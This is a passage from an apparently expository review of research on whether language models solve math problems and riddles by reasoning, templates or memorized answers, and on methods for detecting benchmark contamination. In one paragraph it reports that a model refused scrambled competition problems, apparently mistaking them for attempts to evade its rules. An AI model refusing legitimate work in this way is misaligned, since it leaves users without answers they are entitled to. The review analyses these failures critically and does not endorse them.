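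| Model | Original (%) | One sentence, no number (%) | One sentence with a number (%) | Many sentences with numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 12.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started only three points behind o3 but lost far more, so their scores on the original benchmark gave almost no indication of this difference. The smaller drops deserve less attention. On the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition with 30 problems a year, one numerical sentence lowered o3's score from 88.7% to 87.3%, which is less than half a problem.

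Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added increasing amounts of irrelevant material to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The reasoning model o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash never fell below 80% of their normal accuracy. GPT-4o-mini fell below that line at the mildest level of distraction. But phi4-mini, the weakest of the four models on the unaltered problems, stayed above it, so resistance to distraction does not simply follow overall ability.

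Sun and colleagues also tried deleting the question, so that the text about Josh's house, for example, ends after the 150% increase in value. o3 still gave the original answer 35.2% of the time, and GPT-4o 36.6%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on memory, and they found that the working was the same as for the complete problems. But a solver could guess that the missing question asks for Josh's profit, since that is about the only thing worth asking for, and would then produce the same working. Deleting the question from newly written problems would show how often models can guess it without having seen the original.

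### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Language models can fail very simple problems even without added sentences. The problem in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) is to find how many sisters Alice's brother has, given that Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. If she has four brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters, but a solver that copies the number of sisters from the text will answer two.

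The experimenters changed only N and M and kept the answers at 7 or below, so the arithmetic was trivial, but the leading models of the time still often failed. They did well on control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The total number of girls is also M + 1, so these models could read the problem and remember to count Alice. They had trouble answering from her brother's position. A solver that represents the whole family should be able to answer from anyone's position, so these failures are good evidence that the models often lacked such a representation.

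*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026), a journal paper on the same problem, reports that success rates varied widely with the pair of numbers used. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini did clearly better than ordinary models, but their results also varied.

Neither a template nor a problem model would produce these swings, because a solver that always copies M is always wrong and one that has worked out the family is always right. If success depends on whether Alice has two sisters or four, the model's choice of procedure must depend partly on those numbers. The weakness did not show in standard benchmark scores, which were high for many of these models, and Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that test problems had leaked into the training data. DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini are old models by now, so the swings may not be typical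 of current ones.

### The same problem in scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) keeps each problem's original numbers, because changing them slightly alters the arithmetic. It scrambles the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways that a person could undo with pen and paper. One method reverses the word order, and another puts "not not" before adjectives and numbers. Others mix the letters of two problems or write the text along a winding path through a grid. Where a problem needs decoding, the prompt includes the rule and an instruction to recover the original text before solving the problem.

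GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, lost an average of 3% across the 13 versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. These refusals are failures for someone who wants an answer, but they don't show how the model solves problems.

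The open-weight models' drops in accuracy are also hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text wound through the grid in horizontal rows, but 65% when it wound through in vertical columns. A Qwen3 model's score fell from 16% to about 1%. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid. Language models receive text in pieces that are often longer than a letter, which makes it awkward to follow single letters up and down a column. Decoding also uses tokens, and the experimenters counted any response that reached 32,000 tokens as a failure.

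Success is also ambiguous, because a model that has unscrambled the text has an ordinary AIME problem and could still apply a template or remember the answer. GPT-5.4's result therefore rules out little beyond a strong dependence on the exact appearance of the text.

In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Open-weight models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights did worse as the number of earlier problems grew, even though the final problem stayed the same. Part of the drop in performance in any perturbation test may therefore come from the extra text and working in the model's context.

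### When the old method fails

Huang and colleagues recruited 12 doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds to write their hard perturbations. The students changed as few words as they could in each of the 279 MATH problems, but enough that the original method no longer worked and the answer was different. A second student checked every new answer.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten. Ten of those groups sit in consecutive seats, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12. The method also works for other numbers of people. With twelve, it gives 12/220, or 3/55.

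In the altered version, the three people give presentations in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second must sit next to the third, so the second presenter must be in the middle. Any of the ten people could be in the middle, and either neighbor could go first, so 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders work. The probability is therefore 20/720, or 1/36. The answer 1/12 is tempting because all three still have to sit together, but it ignores the requirement that the second presenter be in the middle.

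Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly noted in one response that the three must sit together, then gave 1/12. We can infer the method from that number, as we can from the 42 units of water in Luchins's jars. But when the experimenters ran the problem 20 times, the model was right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. The same model can evidently solve a problem properly on one attempt and fall back on the old solution on another.

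| Model | Original (%) | Simple perturbation (%) | Hard perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard perturbations, and for most of them the drop was far larger than chance would explain. But the altered problems were also more difficult, because the doctoral students had instructions to write versions that needed deeper understanding and harder skills. A good human student would presumably lose points on them too. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the use of templates and the added difficulty, much as the drop in base 9 did.

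The wrong answers are more helpful. Huang and colleagues read 20 from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved the original or its simple variant. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's sampled errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods or assumptions. If the 40% rate held for all of o1-mini's errors of this kind, it would account for about 22 problems, or 8% of the whole set. But with only 20 errors sampled, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 60%.

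Some of these errors are mild. One original problem requires finding all the integers that satisfy an equation. The altered version changes the equation and requires only the smallest integer, which is 10. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini gave both 10 and 13. Both satisfy the new equation, so the model had solved it but still followed the original instruction to find all the solutions.

A stricter count includes only final answers that exactly match the answer to the original problem. These made up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors (15%) and 14 of GPT-4o's 169 (8%). The higher share does not mean that o1-mini recalled more often, since it had fewer such errors and far fewer errors of other kinds.

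Huang and colleagues also came close to repeating Luchins's experiment. Before each altered problem, they showed the model the original problem with its solution. On simple perturbations, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 58.4% to 83.2%. On hard perturbations, the model solved 57 problems it had previously missed, but missed 27 it had previously solved. For o1-mini, the gains and losses were 24 each, so its score did not change. Some answers would have changed anyway, because the models' answers vary between runs. Still, a worked example seems to have the same mixed effect on a model as practice had on the students with the jars.

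None of the models could run programs in these tests. The experimenters had noticed that a short program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility. A model with programming tools might therefore get 1/36 by listing all 720 orders, without using the old template or having much insight into the new problem.

An even more drastic change leaves a problem with no valid answer. For example, a problem might say that a baker makes 72 rolls and sells 80. A template will still produce a number, while a solver that keeps track of the rolls should flag the contradiction. Golsefid tested four models on several kinds of unanswerable question. All four flagged missing essential information more than 90% of the time, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged impossible premises in only 7% or 8% of cases and otherwise carried on calculating.

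This looks like mechanical use of a procedure, but the instruction to return a final number may have contributed. The weakest model, phi4-mini, also did best, objecting 47% of the time, though it probably didn't understand the problems best. The results may depend as much on a model's willingness to follow the questioner's lead as on its ability to notice that something is wrong.

### Puzzles without their trick

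An experimenter can make the altered version of a famous puzzle easier than the original, so that added difficulty would not explain a model's failure. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, and many of the variants are deliberately trivial.

One of the puzzles has three ants at the corners of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The ants avoid a head-on collision only if all three go clockwise or all three go counterclockwise, which happens in two of the eight cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In one variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They all go the same way, so the probability is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4 to this variant.

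The eleven models in the study were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, o3 was right 59.7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present the gap between o3 and GPT-4o as the benefit of thinking before answering. But the two models also differ in their training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, o3 is a reasoning model, and it missed about 40% of these variants in 2025.

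In the ant puzzle, one model wrote that it was interpreting the odd phrase as "randomly pick a direction". It had noticed the change and treated it as the writer's mistake, so it wasn't blindly repeating an old answer. A person who knew the puzzle might well do the same, since "randomly" makes no sense when the direction is already given as clockwise.

In a well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that have not eaten in years. He should choose the lions, because they must have starved to death. In an altered version, the lions have not eaten for three days. One model still chose the lions and explained that lions cannot survive that long without food or water. This error is hard to excuse as the correction of a suspected typo, because the answer did not suggest that the writer probably meant three years. It instead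 supported the remembered solution with a false claim about lions.

Some of the answer keys are also debatable. In one variant, a man stands on one side of a river on a hot, rainy day and calls his dog from the other side. The dog crosses without using the bridge and without getting its fur wet. According to the key, the dog is bald. The familiar answer, that the river is frozen, makes little sense on a hot day, but baldness is a trick answer too. The graders were also told to mark an answer wrong whenever they were unsure. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers, but the scores may still understate what the models could do.

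The researchers also tried a stricter prompt, which told the model to read the problem twice, ignore memorized solutions and avoid assuming a standard interpretation. If the models failed mostly because they were correcting supposed typos in the problems, these instructions should have fixed most of the errors. Accuracy rose by only 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points across the five open-weight models. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. The prompt also told models to check their work, which may account for some of the gain. Correcting supposed typos can therefore explain only part of the failures, at least for these small models.

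### Knowing a riddle by heart

The riddles that Fascendini and colleagues edited have less debatable answers, and their study contains the best evidence about why models fail on them. Overall, the nine models did much worse on the edited riddles than on the genuine ones, but individual models differed greatly. The last column of the table gives the share of genuine riddles that each model could complete almost word for word after seeing the first 40%, which is a common test for contamination.

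| Model | Genuine riddles (%) | Edited riddles (%) | Recited almost exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on the genuine riddles but much better on the edited ones. It had also memorized far fewer of the riddles. If the edited riddles were simply difficult, we would expect the larger model to do better on them.

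Fascendini and colleagues tested the connection riddle by riddle. They scored each completion by its similarity to the real text, then estimated how the odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) changed with that similarity. When similarity was one standard deviation higher, the odds were 1.43 times as high for the genuine riddle and 0.76 times as high for its edited version. Starting from the average scores, this would raise accuracy on a genuine riddle from 84.9% to about 89% and lower accuracy on an edited version from 50.7% to about 44%.

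These effects are moderate, but they go in opposite directions, which is hard to explain without recall. A more capable model should do better on both versions of a riddle, and any model should do better on both versions of an easier riddle. The analysis also accounted for differences in overall accuracy between models and between riddles. The 95% confidence intervals, 1.10 to 1.84 and 0.64 to 0.90, both exclude 1, so the pattern is unlikely to be noise.

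A model that has memorized a riddle can still solve an edited version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same share of riddles, but Gemini got 86.0% of the edited versions right and Claude 34.6%. Gemini somehow detected when the remembered answer no longer applied. The study does not explain how, and it would be useful to know whether a difference in training was responsible.

Here there is even more reason to suspect a slip by the questioner. In the version of the cowboy riddle given to the models, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Monday, and the question is still how this is possible. Nobody would normally ask that about such an ordinary trip. A sensible reader might conclude that the questioner had misremembered the riddle, especially if the riddle is famous. The odds ratios are also consistent with that explanation.

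Fascendini and colleagues consider the related defense that it is rational to expect a trick in anything that looks like a riddle. They reply that a model acting on this expectation is still not checking whether the problem needs a trick. Their reply applies to a model that never checks, but a model could also check, find no trick and infer that the questioner made a mistake.

Their scoring weakens this objection. They accepted unusual answers that fit the edited text, so a model could say that the horse was named Sunday and still get credit, provided that the cowboy left on a Monday. Many of the edited riddles are also unlikely to be read as mistakes in the wording. In one, the solver has ten peaches, loses three and must explain how there are seven left. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the wording is intentional would be easy, and the results would help to distinguish a model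 that misreads the problem from one that tries to correct it.

The lack of extended reasoning is a bigger limitation. The prompt called for one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left the models almost no room to correct a mistake. The other studies give only indirect evidence about what more reasoning would do. Scrambled text barely hurt GPT-5.4's performance when it reasoned at length, but the original solution was still valid in that test. The reasoning models o1-mini and o3 did worse on hard perturbations than on the originals, but both are much older than GPT-5.4. Extended reasoning seems likely to raise scores on edited riddles considerably, since writing out the days from Sunday to Monday can show that nothing needs explaining.

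The comparison with people is also flawed. Each participant answered six questions, three genuine riddles and three edited ones in random order, while the models saw each question on its own. A person who had just answered two edited riddles had some reason to take the next question literally. More importantly, most participants did not know the riddles. They solved only half of the genuine ones, and the experimenters excluded eight answers from people who had seen the riddle before.

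The study therefore compares models that often knew the original answer with people who usually did not. Heavy practice made Crooks and McNeil's students worse at the extinction problem, so people who have memorized the original riddles might also miss some of the edits. Testing such people would show how much of the gap between humans and models comes from familiarity with the originals.

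## Checking whether the test was in the training data

In the riddle study, a model that could recite a riddle was more likely to miss its edited version, so knowing what a model has seen helps to explain its answers. Few developers publish their training text, so researchers often have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. Most of their methods are designed to find copies of particular test problems, but a model can also learn a solution template from thousands of similar problems without seeing the one in the test.

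### One problem or thousands like it

If the training data contained the exact problem about George's bus trip, a model could memorize its answer. This is *item exposure*. If the data never mentioned George but included 10,000 other round-trip problems, the model could learn the procedure they share. This is *task-type exposure*.

Nwadike and colleagues make a similar distinction between dataset contamination, where the training data include test problems or near copies of them, and task contamination, where the training data include the practice problems that come with a benchmark.

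Models acquire templates through task-type exposure, whereas item exposure leads mainly to instance memorization. Task-type exposure therefore matters more for deciding whether a model used a template, but it is much harder to detect. A search for the text of George's problem would not find the 10,000 other journey problems. It is also unclear which problems to count. A problem about a boat that goes up a river and back is probably the same type, but one about two pipes filling a tank is harder to classify, because it leads to a very similar equation without involving a journey. Developers include textbooks on purpose, so finding many similar problems in the training data is not a sign that anything went wrong.

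### Searching for copies

The most direct method is to search the training text for the test problems. A program splits each problem into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, looks up every run in the training text and reports the share it finds. Researchers treat a problem as contaminated if the share is above some threshold.

A search for matching eight-word runs can miss a copy of a problem after minor edits, even if nobody meant to hide it. A 20-word problem has 13 such runs, and every one includes the 7th or the 14th word. If a website changes just those two words, the search finds no match, even though a model could still learn the answer from that page. The search would also miss a translation. A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model learned anything from it.

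When the training text is secret, researchers can search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 school and professional subjects. They flagged a question if the top five search results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall and 66.7% in philosophy, though the philosophy figure is only six of nine questions. A matching page may also have been published after a model was trained, or the developer may have filtered it out of the training data.

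### Asking for the missing part

Another method, which the riddle study also used, is to have the model complete a truncated problem. This requires no access to the training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cut off competition problems partway through and had several small models continue the text. It counted how often the continuation matched the original word for word, and how often it included the right answer to a question the model had not fully seen.

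One problem, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given those words, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question correctly and then gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, generated a different question. The table shows how often two models completed a problem exactly when given the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
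|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Given truncated versions of these problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Guessing cannot explain such a difference, so Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the problems, probably along with their solutions.

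Models can guess some endings, so a low completion rate may not mean that they trained on the test. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B each completed 10% of AIME 2025, though neither could have trained on it. A rate of zero does not prove that the test was absent from the training data either, because a model may have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

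For multiple-choice questions, an experimenter can hide a wrong option and ask the model for the missing text. Reddy M and Karmakar tested six models this way on each MMLU question, telling them which option was correct. Knowing the subject should not reveal how the examiner worded a wrong answer. In a second task, the models had to restore a missing word in the question.

On average, the models reproduced 14.2% of the hidden options exactly, and at least half the words in 45.8% of them. They restored 47.4% of the missing words. Reddy M and Karmakar count a question as memorized if a model restored the missing word or at least half the hidden option. This gives a rate of 72.5%, and they conclude that models have memorized the vast majority of the questions.

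That is far too strong, because they compare these rates with chance levels that are much too low. For the missing word, they assume a random guess from the whole vocabulary, but the rest of the sentence greatly narrows the choice. The gap in "the boiling ___ of water", for example, is easy to fill. A missing wrong option can also be predictable. If the visible options are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, false", the fourth is obviously "false, true". Running the same test on questions written after the models were trained would show how often the models can guess correctly.

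The figures for DeepSeek-R1 are also suspect. It supposedly reproduced at least half the words in 76.6% of the hidden options, a higher share than any other model, but never a whole option or a single missing word. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual kind of distributed memory. But in another of their experiments, the same model scored 29.2% on ordinary MMLU questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. An error in reading its responses therefore seems much more likely.

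### Seeing whether an example helps

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, a method that measures how well a model predicts a test item with and without another item from the same test in the prompt. It doesn't require judging what the model writes. The added item should improve prediction on an unfamiliar test, because it shows the model the style and format. If the model has already memorized the test, the added item helps little and may disrupt recall.

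For each item x, the program first calculates the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of x. It then puts another randomly chosen item, c, in front of x and repeats the calculation. The difference is

Δ(x) = log p(x | c) − log p(x).

The contamination score is the share of the N items for which the example made the prediction worse:

S = (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / N.

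Suppose a model gives the tokens of a question a typical probability of 0.50. If this rises to 0.55 after the example, Δ is log(0.55/0.50), or about 0.10, and the item does not count towards the score. If it drops to 0.45, Δ is about −0.11 and the item counts. If 60 out of 100 items count, the score is 60%.

Zawalski and colleagues tested the method on 13 models whose training data are public. In 99.9% of comparisons, a collection of text that a model had trained on scored higher than one it had not. The figure for the best of three older methods was 89.6%. Many of the unseen collections were recent benchmarks and news, so they differed from the seen ones in more than exposure. But scores also rose above 90% when the researchers trained a model further on a chosen collection, which is better evidence that exposure itself raises the score.

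Training on some MMLU questions also gave a model a high CoDeC score on *other* MMLU questions. CoDeC therefore detects some exposure to the type of task, which searches for copies miss, but it cannot distinguish this from exposure to the specific questions. Zawalski and colleagues compare such a model to a mathematician who has studied every past Olympiad problem and knows that the problems never include unnecessary assumptions. They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and advise comparing lower scores across models, since a very varied test can produce a score as high as 60% even if it is new.

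In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used CoDeC to check their benchmarks. Qwen3-4B's CoDeC score was 45.9% on MATH and 28.2% on GSM8K. Pythia-1.4B, whose training data are older than MATH, scored 14.9% and 1.3%. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that much of the MATH test set can be solved by recall. But the score measures how predictable the text is, not whether the model can retrieve answers, and 45.9% is well below the warning level.

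Their results also show how a low CoDeC score can mislead. They made a variant of GSM8K that keeps the stories but redefines the four arithmetic operations, so that the old answers are wrong. Falcon3-3B's score fell from 78.1% on the original to 0.0% on the variant, presumably because the new definitions in the text made the example useful again. Zawalski and colleagues found that even adding labels or changing the spacing lowers the score. CoDeC also requires the model's token probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

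### Writing the test again

Using a new test avoids the need to search the training data for copies of an old one. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a private set of about 1,200 new grade-school math problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model should do equally well on both sets if it had learned to solve such problems, and worse on GSM1k if it had memorized GSM8K. Some models' scores were lower on GSM1k by several percentage points or more, but the strongest models of the time lost very little.

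The comparison is less reliable if the two tests differ in difficulty, and once a new test is published, later models may train on it. More importantly, GSM1k was designed to be similar to GSM8K, so it works like a large set of simple perturbations, which a model with good templates can pass.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In 2025, a dispute over Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models showed how much contamination can confuse research. That June, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported reinforcement learning experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. An answer normally scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, but Shao and colleagues replaced this score with worse and worse substitutes. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%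 on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so whatever produced those 21.4 points must already have been in the model. But the scores of Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or fell with random or wrong rewards. The age of the test mattered too. Random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the model, all the substitute rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

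Shao and colleagues suggested that training had brought out the model's useful habit of writing Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, it used code in as many as 95.6% of its answers. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

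Random rewards raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it, on average, but they could still strengthen a habit because of clipping. GRPO clips, or limits, how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. In an example from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, a token with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6 in one update, while the upper limit for a token with probability 0.85 would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach and so doesn't restrict the increase. Over many updates, this could favour whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the steady gains disappeared, though scores in some runs still rose or fell by chance.

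Wu, Zhang and colleagues blamed contamination instead. Their completion tests had shown that the model had memorized many MATH-500 problems, and they argued that random rewards helped it retrieve the stored answers. To check, they generated long arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

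This evidence is weaker than it seems because the new problems were also of a different kind. They involved five or ten steps of arithmetic with answers such as 8586.00036544592, while MATH-500 consists of competition problems. Random rewards might have failed because the model had no good habit to bring out for that kind of arithmetic.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They found puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B could never complete from a partial question but could often solve in several attempts. On one set, which uses newly defined mathematical operations, random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. On logic puzzles that the models could rarely solve, random rewards had almost no effect. They concluded that random rewards help with tasks a model is already good at, whether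 or not it has seen the test.

Other critics questioned the size of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu pointed out that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had reported lower starting scores than standard evaluations of the same models, so part of the improvement might come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. A LessWrong commenter objected that a better evaluation might raise the scores before and after training equally. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better when they removed the chat formatting from the prompt, and they attribute much of the apparent improvement from training to learning the format.

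The training algorithm also mattered. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left scores flat under simpler methods but could raise or lower them considerably under GRPO. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that the bias from clipping was too small to explain the gains.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) later found some support for the contamination account in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. As training with wrong rewards went on, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of the problems and solutions. This did not happen on the newer LiveMathBench, or with Llama. The pattern is what we would expect if training had strengthened a shortcut to stored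 answers. However, when Yan and colleagues ran tests inside the network, they assumed much of what they set out to show, because they treated any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked.

They also studied MATH-500 and Minerva Math, where spurious rewards produced the largest gains, as contaminated benchmarks. But in the completion tests by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, the model finished only one of the 272 Minerva problems when given the first 60% of each. Either the model had memorized the Minerva answers without the questions, or something other than stored answers produced the gain.

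*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) points to the same possibility. The experimenters trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on problems made of randomly chosen tokens. As long as the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real, held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens cannot trigger recall of particular problems, so the training must have strengthened some more general behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review, treats the cause of the Qwen2.5 gains as an open question, but warns that benchmarks older than a model can make any reward look useful.

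Qwen2.5 had almost certainly memorized much of MATH-500, but random rewards may not have worked mainly by getting the model to recall those answers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers. When they rewrote the story around the problem, it stopped using code. These results fit a template better, with familiar wording triggering a general procedure. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

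### How much does exposure change a score?

Finding a test in a model's training data does not show how much it raised the model's score. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination added about four percentage points to MMLU scores, but they get this by multiplying accuracy, the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, which they did not measure for these models.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by experiment. Singh generated 2,048 small tasks in which the model had to choose one of four values to complete a database query or a Python program. Only one value worked on every hidden test, and an arbitrary code determined which. Nothing in the task revealed the right value, so a model that had not seen the answers could only guess and would be right 25% of the time.

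For each model and kind of task, Singh then trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. Singh trained one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Every task therefore had one version of the model that was trained on its answer and one that was not, so differences in difficulty could not affect the comparison.

| Model | Kind of task | Answer not seen (%) | Answer seen (%) | Effect (points) |
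|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database query | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database query | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 |

All four effects were far larger than chance would explain, but small given that training repeated each answer 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats. If a model recalls a share r of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is r + (1 − r)/4, so an effect of 10.66 points means it recalled about 14% of the answers, and the smallest effect means it recalled about 4%. Singh also applied the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength, so these sizes may not be typical of ordinary training.

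The effect was still between 3.21 and 10.31 points after rewording, and between 2.80 and 5.60 points when Singh changed the names and structure of the data but kept the underlying task. A model can therefore benefit from a memorized answer even when the question looks different, so changing only the wording may fail to expose instance memorization.

LeakScale cannot show how exposure affects performance on problems a model can work out. A memorized answer adds nothing if the model would have been right anyway, but it may help a great deal if the problem is slightly too hard for the model.

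### Seen problems and familiar ones

Even if a test problem was in the training data, that does not prove the model recalled the answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, the family at the centre of the dispute. They gave the models 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages, cut off the written working at different points and asked for an answer. With no written working, the largest model was right about 20% of the time in English, French and Chinese. It could have remembered those answers or calculated them internally.

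The models did much worse in Swahili, but this doesn't show whether they recalled or calculated their answers, because they had probably seen fewer Swahili solutions and had less practice at understanding Swahili. Problem difficulty is better evidence. On translated AIME problems, unlike on easier ones, the models rarely had the right answer before writing out most of their working. Reciting a stored answer should take no more work for a hard problem than for an easy one, so this difference suggests that the models were calculating at least some of the easy answers. The evidence would be weaker if they had memorized fewer AIME answers.

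Liu and colleagues also edited the questions to check for memorization. They found some, but the models could still often answer early in widely used languages, and larger models did so more. Some of these models therefore seem able to solve benchmark problems despite having memorized parts of the benchmark. But a model that calculates silently may still be following a solution template, since grade-school problems have standard procedures.

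A clean test also doesn't prove that a language model built a new model of the problem. The arithmetic expressions Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated were all new, but each step was addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, which any language model has seen many times. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on these long calculations than its best result in 16 attempts before training. Memorized answers cannot explain this improvement, but the simplest explanation is that the model became more reliable at combining operations it already knew.

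Each year's AIME problems are new, but their writers draw on the same school mathematics as in earlier years, and the training data contain decades of past papers with solutions. A high score on AIME 2025 is therefore much stronger evidence against memorized answers than against recalled templates. Hard perturbations of newly written problems would be a better test for templates.

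## Puzzles designed to be unlike the training data

Some researchers have invented new types of puzzle, rather than new problems of a familiar type, hoping that models would have no template to recall. The best known are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced in 2019.

### Chollet's argument about skill

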